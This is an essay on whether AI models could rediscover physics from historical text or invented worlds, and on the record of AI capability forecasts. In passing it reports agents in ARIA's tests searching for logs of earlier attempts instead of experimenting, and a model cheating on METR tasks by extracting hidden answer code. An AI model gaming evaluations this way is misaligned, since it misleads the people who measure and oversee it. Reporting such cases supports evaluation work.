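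The evidence came from the radiation of hot bodies, radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This version of the model scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and he reports that a later version did better. A score like this doesn't measure how close the model came to a new concept. The model could have earned credit for identifying the old theory's failure, as Kelvin did in 1900, without proposing a replacement.

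Modern knowledge could also have reached the model through its training text and its fine-tuning. Hla states in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the training text for his standard model, which has 22 billion tokens, includes some text from after 1900. He also built a separate line of models from strictly older text. The version that scored 0.58 started from 22 billion tokens, so its training text probably included the later material. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report in *A Language Model from 1913* that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern language models wrote freely.

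Rewards during training can introduce modern knowledge even if every training text is old. Suppose one in a thousand of the model's answers is that light carries energy in fixed amounts, and the rest describe vibrations in the ether. Any grader today, human or machine, can identify the answer physicists later accepted. If the grader rewards that answer, training can make it the model's usual one. Although the model produced the answer itself, the reason for preferring it would have come from the grader, and finding that reason was the hard part for a physicist in 1900.

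The choice of clues helps in a similar way. If physicists in 1900 had 20 puzzling results, there were 1,140 ways to pick three of them. Someone who hands over the three that led to quantum theory and nuclear physics has already done much of the searching. Some of the evidence also came after 1900. Philipp Lenard found only in 1902 that brighter light doesn't give the electrons more energy, the result that classical physics could not explain. The Einstein Test allows new evidence, but only if the system asks for the experiment. Hla's set-up can show at best that a teacher who knows the answer can lead a small model towards it.

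### Talkie and TypewriterLM

Other researchers have built larger historical models but haven't yet published discovery tests with them. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) described their model, talkie, as the largest historical model they knew of in April. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents.

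They suggest asking such models to come up with inventions from after their cutoff, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the abstract computing machines that Alan Turing described in 1936. Hassabis's test would not work on Talkie, because physicists had published general relativity and most of quantum mechanics by 1930.

Levine and colleagues tested whether their historical models could learn something entirely outside their training text. They gave the models a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. In the best example, a model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the function that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. All the correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples.

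Simon Willison's note *Introducing talkie* (2026) describes a less formal test. He asked Talkie for an SVG, a type of computer image file, of a pelican riding a bicycle. The reply described the bird's posture on the saddle and included the claim that somebody had generated an SVG of a pelican in 1860. Talkie had no concept of an SVG, but it generated an answer rather than a question like that of the man in MacIntyre's story, who asks what a wheel is.

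TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues built, is the closest match to Hassabis's proposal because it has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They trained it on about two and a half passes through a collection of 54 billion tokens. Almost 98 per cent of the collection comes from books in Harvard's library, and most of the text dates from between 1800 and 1900. Papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13 per cent. The text is in English, whereas Einstein wrote his papers of 1905, 1907 and 1911 in German. The collection may therefore contain very little about the physics that the model is supposed to have been trained on before the test.

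Luo, Shinnick and colleagues compared the three models on school science questions, most with four options, and on historical events from before and after each cutoff. For the events, the table counts an answer if the model added correct information beyond what the question gave, even if it got the year wrong.

| | GPT-1900 | TypewriterLM | Talkie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of text | 1900 | 1913 | 1930 |
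| Parameters | 3.3 billion | 7.2 billion | 13 billion |
| Easier science questions | 36.7% | 43.3% | 55.8% |
| Harder science questions | 23.9% | 27.9% | 35.6% |
| Earlier events recalled | 13.5% | 20.3% | 53.3% |
| Later events recalled | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with only 4 billion parameters, got 51.6 per cent of them right. Part of the difference comes from the modern wording of the questions, but a model that does poorly on school science is unlikely to discover general relativity, even if a larger one could.

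### Leaks and the shortage of old text

The last row of the table shows that later knowledge leaked into all three models. In addition to the events in the table, Levine and colleagues found some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany in Talkie's knowledge. Their filter searched each document for telltale phrases but missed some modern text. Old books often contain later introductions or footnotes, and some documents are misdated.

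Luo, Shinnick and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library records. The record for a journal or other series may give the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can be mistaken for a text from before 1913.

The low leak rates in the table understate how much the training text covers later events, because a model can recall only part of that text. TypewriterLM recalled about a fifth of the events before its cutoff. If it recalled leaked events equally well, its training text would cover about 3 per cent of the later events, five times the rate in the table. The true share could be higher, since a model can easily fail to learn something that appears only once. In a discovery test, even one leaked page could matter if it explained the right theory.

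Fine-tuning can introduce further leaks. Levine and colleagues took Talkie's first example conversations from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. They admit that this shaped its behaviour, and after training, an earlier version wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites. Willison also thinks that using modern models means the chat version isn't entirely free of modern influence.

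Luo, Shinnick and colleagues kept an example answer for TypewriterLM only if nearly all its words came from a passage printed before 1913, with exceptions for common words such as "the" and "this". This is the safest of the three methods, although Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions.

Historical models face a shortage of text that better filtering won't solve. Their makers depend on scans of old books and newspapers, which software often misreads. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on the raw output of older scanning software learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple corrections raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts, which ruins the text for this purpose. The team estimates that it could collect over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as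 capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, though an earlier cutoff would leave less text.

A failed test would therefore be hard to interpret. To help interpret it, we could train a second model in the same way on text up to 1925. If that model couldn't explain general relativity even after reading about it, we would learn almost nothing from the earlier model's failure to discover the theory.

### Asking a modern model to forget

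Telling a strong modern model to ignore everything after 1911 would be much easier. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions on three models in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* A plain instruction worked 65 to 81 per cent of the time when the question was directly about a later event, and 39 to 62 per cent of the time when the later event only affected the answer indirectly. Every model answered all of these questions correctly without the instruction, so the models had the later knowledge to suppress.

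The indirect questions are closer to scientific discovery, because a model could use its knowledge of a theory without mentioning it. Asking the models to think step by step made the problem worse. GPT-4o's success rate on the indirect questions fell from 51 to 25 per cent, possibly because the reasoning brought up facts it was supposed to ignore. Asai and colleagues got better results by having the model first restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates, but the three models still succeeded only 59 to 70 per cent of the time.

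Newer models may follow the instruction more reliably, but a model that withholds an answer still contains it. If such a model derived general relativity from the evidence of 1911, nobody could tell whether it had worked out the theory from that evidence or had relied on its memory of the theory at each step.

Comparing a historical model with a modern one doesn't isolate the effect of the cutoff either, because no available model differs from a historical one in its cutoff alone, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments*. Levine and colleagues trained a modern counterpart to Talkie with the same design and amount of computing, but on web text, which was cleaner and covered different subjects.

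### Worlds with invented laws

Researchers can avoid these problems by inventing a world whose laws appear in no textbook. They can then test the strongest models available, since the answer can't be in any model's training data.

The British research funder ARIA did this in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). It built five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, each with about five hidden rules that don't hold on Earth. An AI system called Albert could experiment in each world with three to six simulated instruments. It worked in a loop:

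1. One part of the system made some first observations.
2. A second part proposed several hypotheses, with an experiment for each.
3. A third part chose the most useful one to test next.
4. A fourth part ran the experiment and recorded the result.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeated until the third part decided that the theory was complete, or until 24 hours had passed.

ARIA tried Albert with different language models. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world and all but one of the rules of the causal world. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. With either model, it found at most three rules in each of the other three worlds, so its total with GPT-5.5 was at most about 18 of the 25 rules. ARIA reports a large improvement over the six months before June, and stronger models have appeared since.

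The scoring was generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. A model that solved a world in 30 per cent of its runs would therefore get full marks about 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³). There was no penalty for wrong rules, so a model could gain by submitting every rule that seemed plausible. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, and ARIA had to block access to the logs.

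Zhang's test was stricter. He gave three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten to twelve descriptions in everyday language of events in an unfamiliar world. The models had to work out the rules, state them precisely, and predict what would happen in new situations. In one world, force equals mass times velocity, so a cart stops as soon as nobody is pushing it. The models passed 6 of 15 trials there, 6 of 15 in a world that follows Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in Decay World, which has invented laws in four areas.

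In Decay World the models almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall. They often got the amount wrong because they went back to the formulas of real physics. Kuhn described a similar failure to give up old theories among scientists. When Zhang asked the models to review their work, they reported no error in at least two thirds of the trials that contained one.

Unlike historical tests, tests in invented worlds are limited to concepts the designers already understand, because the designers have to write the hidden laws. A model can therefore succeed by finding an unexpected relation between familiar quantities, such as force and velocity. Such a discovery is more like Wien's or Planck's formula for radiation than like the wave function. ARIA leaves open whether language models can invent new categories and asks for ideas about how to find out.

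### Whether language models can make Einstein's jump

Tom Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that no current language model would pass Hassabis's test. Einstein once drew scientific discovery as a cycle in which a scientist jumps from experience to axioms, deduces their consequences and checks these against experience. Zahavy thinks that language models are good at induction (finding a general pattern in many cases) and increasingly good at deduction, but that the jump to axioms requires abduction (inventing an explanation for something surprising).

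Zahavy first rules out induction. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had little to learn from, because Newton's theory of gravity had almost none. To explain Mercury's orbit, such a system would probably have added an extra planet, Vulcan, instead of revising the concepts of space and time. He then rules out deduction, because Einstein's axioms were premises and not conclusions. According to Zahavy, Einstein found them by imagining what a person would feel in a falling or accelerating box. A language model can't do this because it has only words about falling. He suggests giving AI systems a realistic simulated world to act in.

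The argument from missing errors is good, but it depends on the choice of general relativity. Quantum theory began with large errors that a system driven by errors could have used in 1900. Rayleigh's formula implied infinite energy, and the measured heat capacity of gases was far from the predicted value. Hassabis picked an unusually hard target, and a model that failed to reach it might still anticipate theories that start from a clear conflict with measurement.

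The argument about bodily experience is weaker. Werner Heisenberg arrived at quantum mechanics in 1925 by giving up any picture of the electron's orbit and working only with the frequencies and intensities of light, and nobody has bodily experience of being an electron. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) argues that a single real case of a system without a body making the jump would refute the claim that none can. The paper presents a limited case of this kind and doesn't claim that current models are creative scientists in general. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) treats the limit as an open question because Google's Co-Scientist system has proposed hypotheses, and experimenters later confirmed selected predictions from them. But those hypotheses didn't replace the basic concepts of biology, so they are compatible with Zahavy's argument.

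*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) is closer to Zahavy's view. It argues that abduction begins when a theory's existing rules become untenable. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests something close to this with 259 mathematical problems. Each has a usual answer, but added conditions exclude that answer and leave only one correct structure. Several of the fourteen models produced the correct structure instead of the usual answer. However, the problems supplied the conditions and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself which conditions a theory of gravity should meet.

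A success in Hassabis's test might not refute Zahavy either. Zahavy's main example of the jump is the equivalence principle, which Einstein published in 1907, so a complete collection of texts from before 1911 would contain it. Zahavy concedes that a modern model could plausibly derive the final equations from Einstein's assumptions of 1915. A test of the first jump would need a cutoff of 1906.

Shalyt and colleagues think AI models lack judgment rather than creativity. They divide discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks, and find no AI discovery of the third kind. In their view, a computer can generate any number of new ideas, but it is hard to judge which one is worth years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they make that judgment, so models have little to learn from. Training also pushes models towards the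 consensus of a field, and revolutionary ideas look wrong when judged by that consensus.

AI systems have answered open questions in mathematics. Zhang reports that an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, and that nine outside mathematicians helped verify it. Shalyt and colleagues report that a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found by Anthropic's Fable, has since led to a more general, geometric explanation. These results show that models can find things that experts missed, but people had posed both questions decades earlier.

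Shalyt and colleagues think historical tests and tests in invented worlds would be informative whatever the result. If AI systems passed both but still produced no new physics, the obstacle might be that the remaining theories are too complex or too hard to test. That conclusion would follow only if the tests were about as hard as the real problem. Finding five rules in a day with reliable instruments is much easier than finding a quantum theory of gravity, for which physicists have almost no relevant measurements.

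With today's small historical models, a success would also change people's estimates much more than a failure would. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a large enough language model could discover a theory like general relativity. She estimates that a small historical model would have a 5 per cent chance of passing the test if this is true, and a 4 per cent chance if it is false, because of leaks and hints. A failure would then lower her estimate from 50 per cent to 49.7, and a success would raise it to 56. If the examiners reduced the chance of passing through leaks and hints to 0.1 per cent, a failure would lower her estimate to about 49 per cent, and a success would raise it to 98.

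## Speculation about advanced AI as scientific forecasting

The person in the last example was estimating what AI systems will one day be able to do. Many researchers publish such estimates, often with dates. We can score an estimate afterwards only if it gives a defined quantity, a date, and a probability or range. Judging it beforehand also requires a basis we can check, such as a measured trend.

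"Human-level AI will arrive by 2040" has a date but nothing else on that list. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes a forecast that has all four. The forecast uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR gives the models software tasks and measures the length of each task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then estimates each model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time.

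When the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. She gave a 20 per cent chance that it would be under about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance that it would be over about 40. Extrapolating from past growth gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised her figure because recent growth might have been faster. If she made many such forecasts, about 60 per cent of the results should fall inside her ranges, so one result outside wouldn't prove her wrong.

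### Dates for human-level AI, 1950 to 2012

Earlier forecasters had no such measurements. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined their record. They counted any claim about future AI that evidence could refute as a prediction, and distinguished four types:

1. Timelines and outcomes, such as "an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000".
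2. Scenarios, which state what will follow if a condition is met. For example, if somebody builds a human-level AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run, many people will lose their jobs.
3. Plans, which claim that a method would work if somebody tried it, such as scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer.
4. Claims about the obstacles to AI or about AI in general, such as David Deutsch's claim that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of knowledge.

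Of the 257 AI predictions in a database covering 1950 to 2012, 95 gave a timeline. When dates after 2100 are left out, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predicted dates and 27 for non-experts'. The dates showed no sign of converging over time.

We can draw a conclusion about accuracy from this spread without knowing when human-level AI will arrive. If it arrives in year T, the average squared error of a group's forecasts is

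(standard deviation)² + (average forecast − T)².

The second term can't be negative, so the experts' typical error, the square root of this sum, is at least 26 years even if their average forecast turns out to be exactly right.

More than a third of the forecasters expected AI to arrive 15 to 25 years after they made their predictions. This was true of both experts and non-experts, and of people whose predicted dates had already passed. Someone who always answers "in about 20 years" makes the predicted date a year later every year, whatever the evidence.

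Armstrong and colleagues blame poor predictions about AI more on the nature of the task than on the experts. Experts tend to judge well when a problem recurs, can be broken into parts and gives quick feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether she was right, but people predicting human-level AI had no earlier case to learn from.

Well-qualified researchers have also misjudged how quickly AI would advance. In 1955 four researchers, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed the Dartmouth conference that gave artificial intelligence its name. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming concepts. Armstrong and colleagues found the proposal careful and well organised, and judged that it would have seemed the most reliable prediction available. The problems all turned out to be much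 harder than the four expected.

The 95 forecasts come from people who chose to publish a date, and all of them predate large language models. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that allowed a cleaner comparison between experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects. Experts gave a probability of 8.6 per cent that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached the standard in July 2025. The experts did a little better, but both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the opposite of the Dartmouth mistake.

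### One year of METR's trend

METR's first paper on time horizons, published in March 2025, gave a doubling time of 207 days. A model with a horizon of H₀ should then have a successor, t days later, with a horizon of

H = H₀ × 2^(t/207).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 346 days later, when the trend of doubling every 207 days implied a horizon of about 190 minutes (60 × 2^(346/207)). METR measured about 12 hours, nearly four times as long. The increase from 60 minutes is about 3.6 doublings, or one every 97 days.

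In the meantime, METR (2026) had expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and changed its testing software, both in January. The 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the revised figure (the old one was 56), so the starting point hardly changed. But for models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones, mainly because the older models did worse and some of the newer ones did better. A doubling time of 131 days would have implied a little over six hours for Opus 4.6, still only about half the measured figure.

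The choice of starting year matters even more:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

A forecaster has to choose between these rates, and the measurements don't show which one will continue. According to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's original report had already mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months, based on six data points. Someone who used that range would have correctly forecast between 5 and 14 hours for Opus 4.6, though six points are weak evidence for abandoning a six-year trend. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) accounts for a sizable share of developers' spending on computing.

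Cotra concluded from Opus 4.6 that her forecast for the end of 2026 was too low. Even at the slowest rate in the table, 12 hours in February would grow to about 38 hours by the end of December, close to the top of her range.

It may be hard to find out how far off she was. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. In May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on the tasks more often than any other public model tested in the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

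*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. These help measure stronger models, but Cotra's forecast was about the old tasks, and a new set can have a different trend, as METR found in January.

### From task length to a date

Forecasters need some way to extrapolate from a 12-hour horizon to advanced AI. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular forecasts, first did this by choosing a horizon long enough to count as advanced AI. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

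Kokotajlo changed his forecast partly because METR's measurements led him to shorten his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. This part of the forecast depends on his judgment, since nobody has measured what a model with a one-year horizon can do. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon, if any, would be enough, and they began to rely more on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

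Their largest revision came in November, after METR had spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

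In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (about 2 to the power of 0.8). They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

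The speed-up was a failure for their August forecasts, since even the most aggressive version of their model had given it a probability below 4 per cent. They say so openly, which is to their credit. But if something looks that unlikely, the estimate may be wrong instead of the model. Suppose METR was five times as likely to arrive at such an estimate if the speed-up was real as if it wasn't. A forecaster who started at 4 per cent should then have a credence of

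(0.04 × 5)/(0.04 × 5 + 0.96) ≈ 0.17.

Lifland and colleagues could reply that the surprise gave them reason to distrust the 4 per cent, and they do discuss where their model went wrong. But one of their new methods keeps the same model and discards every run that doesn't match the speed-up. Its median date is February 2027, while their simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Outsiders also can't fully check the evidence behind the new forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who saw it all. The forecast specifies a milestone and a date, so later events can still show whether it was right. Until then, readers have to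 rely on METR's judgment more than they would with a published trend.

The group has overestimated the pace of progress as well as underestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent.

### How definitions move the date

Forecasters with the same evidence still disagree. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent. He also warns that people who talk about "timelines" often have different milestones in mind. Lifland and colleagues, for example, give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

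The effect of definitions is clearest in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and her colleagues carried out in 2023. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. On a separate question, they gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to fully automate every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. The 69-year gap therefore reflects how the researchers understood the questions, not what they knew about technology.

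This gap is much larger than the difference between Lifland and colleagues and Mowshowitz, which suggests that much of the spread in published dates comes from wording. But some of it is real disagreement, since Mowshowitz gave the same milestone a lower probability than Lifland and colleagues did.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make and score forecasts, tries to avoid ambiguity by writing detailed tests. Its question about the first general AI system requires, among other things, that the system assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions. A forecaster who expects rapid progress in software and slow progress in robotics could consistently give a late date for this question and an early date for an automated coder.

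When a milestone is vague, people who have seen the same results can disagree about whether it has already happened. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back on this as about the time artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmark OpenAI had cited, denied that a top score proves AGI has arrived.

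Another problem with surveys is that people who expect advanced AI soon may be more likely to answer them. Fisher and Severini (2025) raise this problem in *Making AI Inevitable*, about the surveys that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his 2014 book on superintelligence. Only 31 per cent of the people contacted replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators.

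### Bengio and the history of long-range forecasts

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, once rejected all forecasts that put a date on advances in AI. His 2022 blog post *Superintelligence* responded to a newspaper article predicting that AI would surpass the human brain by 2029. He wrote that there was "no scientific basis for making such predictions", because research can stall for decades, as it has on unifying the forces of physics, or speed up after a breakthrough, as it did with deep learning. He thought readers should be more suspicious of more precise dates.

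Bengio was nevertheless confident that people would be able to build AI smarter than themselves. He reasoned that human brains are complex machines, so intelligence is physically possible, and that a computer can have more memory and fewer biases than a person. He was much less sure that AI could become vastly more intelligent, since some computing problems become exponentially harder as they grow. He therefore accepted a level 1 forecast (that a problem will be solved) but rejected a level 2 forecast (when it will be solved).

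Bengio had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, he thought it might take 5 to 20 years. His main reason was that AI systems had mastered language much sooner than he had expected. Changing his estimate was reasonable, and the new range was wide enough to fit his earlier warning about precision. But in 2022 he had denied that such dates have any basis, and now he was giving one himself. The 2022 objection was too strong, because a forecaster who doesn't know whether research will stall or speed up can still give probabilities to both. His practical advice didn't depend on the date, since he had already argued in 2022 that governments should start regulating at once because nobody knew how fast AI would advance.

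Fisher and Severini think the disagreement is mostly philosophical. They divide the two sides into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. Strong transformationalists are certain of this change, while strong sceptics reject long-range forecasting altogether. The weak versions of both positions use probabilities or models. Both sides have to answer three questions that Fisher and Severini think science can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and how we would recognise it, how far ahead people can reasonably predict technology, and whether progress will speed up, continue steadily or stall.

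Forecasts based on growth curves have both overestimated and underestimated growth. In the first decade of the twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and extended the pattern to human thought. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis, a critic of such exponential extrapolations, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent and still rising.

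These two kinds of curve are easy to confuse. An S-shaped (logistic) curve with a ceiling K follows

y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time at which y reaches half of K. Long before t₀, this is almost the same as the exponential Ke^(r(t − t₀)). When y has reached a tenth of the ceiling, it is only 10 per cent below the exponential, and at half the ceiling it is 50 per cent below. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, around an estimate of 320. A single measurement that uncertain could not reliably show that a model was already halfway to a ceiling.

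Fisher and Severini describe the study of technology over such long periods as pre-paradigmatic in Kuhn's sense, because its researchers share no framework for analysing evidence. This description fits attempts to draw one curve from the Big Bang to the present. It applies less well to METR's trend, which researchers can test again within months. Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher fall somewhere between, because they extend a few years of measurements to a kind of system that nobody has measured.

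Fisher and Severini also point out that believing powerful AI will arrive soon encourages companies and governments to race to build it. A forecast about AI can therefore help bring about what it predicts, or prevent it by alarming people enough to slow development. This is why Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If somebody does, nobody will be able to properly test their forecast about 2027.

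### Deutsch's missing idea

Deutsch has a more fundamental objection. In a 2012 essay in the magazine *Aeon*, he accepted that general AI is possible, since a computer can in principle simulate any physical process, including the workings of a brain. But he thought its arrival depended on an idea that nobody has had. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A general AI must be able to create new explanations, as people do.
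2. Nobody can program a computer to do this without understanding how people create explanations.
3. That understanding would be a new philosophical theory, which we don't have.
4. As Popper argued, nobody can predict the content of new knowledge before someone creates it.
5. So nobody can predict when general AI will arrive.

Even if the first four steps are right, the fifth doesn't follow, because someone who can't describe an idea in advance can still estimate when somebody will have it. But the estimate may be poor. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish grind, where enough work will reliably solve a problem, from insight, where someone needs an unexpected idea. Project managers can often predict quite well how long grind will take, but mathematicians have little idea when one of them will prove the Riemann hypothesis.

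Suppose the missing idea has the same chance of appearing each year. If that chance is 1 per cent, the idea has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing within ten years. If it is 10 per cent, the chance within ten years is about 65 per cent. Deutsch is right that we have no good way to choose between these two yearly rates, but we can still make a forecast with a wide range.

The second premise is more important, because without it general AI might need only routine work. Evolution produced human minds without understanding anything. Farmers bred better cattle for centuries before anyone had a theory of genetics, and developers train language models to do many things that nobody can explain in detail. Deutsch can reply that evolution took billions of years and that nobody has shown that training can produce the ability to create explanations. But that reply doesn't establish his premise,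 which is that nobody could produce it this way.

### Forecasting a capability without a theory

If capabilities can grow without a theory that explains them, forecasters may be able to predict them without one. Mendeleev predicted the properties of gallium without such a theory. A similar forecast of AI could be right about what the systems do, even though we would learn nothing from it about the concepts of a future science of intelligence.

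The narrowest test concerns a language model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

to much smaller models, where C is the amount of computing used in training and a, b and c are constants, with b negative. The largest of these models used no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and the formula still predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. OpenAI had no theory of how the model would come to write essays or programs. It also had no comparable formula for many of the things people wanted the model to do, and admitted that some abilities remained hard to predict.

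METR's trend is a harder test because it concerns useful tasks. It correctly implied rapid growth, but after one year the actual figure was almost four times the projected one. The trend was accurate enough to refute the view that nobody can say anything about future capabilities, but not to give a reliable date several years ahead.

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, and so exaggerate what AI can do in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports his claim about the level of AI's practical ability. In October the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. By this measure their 50 per cent horizon was at most a few hours, whereas Opus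 4.6 had reached 12 hours on METR's tasks in February.

The evidence on growth is less clear. In March the agents completed only 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. In October they did better than that on tasks twice as long, so the task length they could handle at that success rate more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend. Naam looks at 80 per cent success instead and finds much slower growth from June to October than the forecasts implied. Both findings can be true if agents succeed at some harder tasks but remain unreliable on easier ones. The higher success rate matters more to a company that wants to replace its researchers.

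The tasks closest to Deutsch's concern are those that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deutsch could take these results as a sign that the models lack the ability to create explanations. But in 2022 most forecasters thought it very unlikely that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad within three years, so a present failure is weak evidence that existing methods can't succeed. Deutsch's second premise will become harder to defend if models trained by the same methods begin to design evaluations that METR's staff want to use. But if models' scores on designing evaluations stay near zero while their time horizons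 keep doubling, forecasters will have to stop using time horizons to measure progress towards general AI.

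## Speculation about advanced AI as philosophical argument

Deutsch wanted his argument about creating explanations to cover every possible program, including ones nobody had written. Other philosophers and computer scientists have tried to work out what any sufficiently capable system would do, whatever its design. They reason from premises instead of extending a measured trend, so their arguments could be sound even if nobody can say when such a system will exist.

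### The intelligence explosion

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*).

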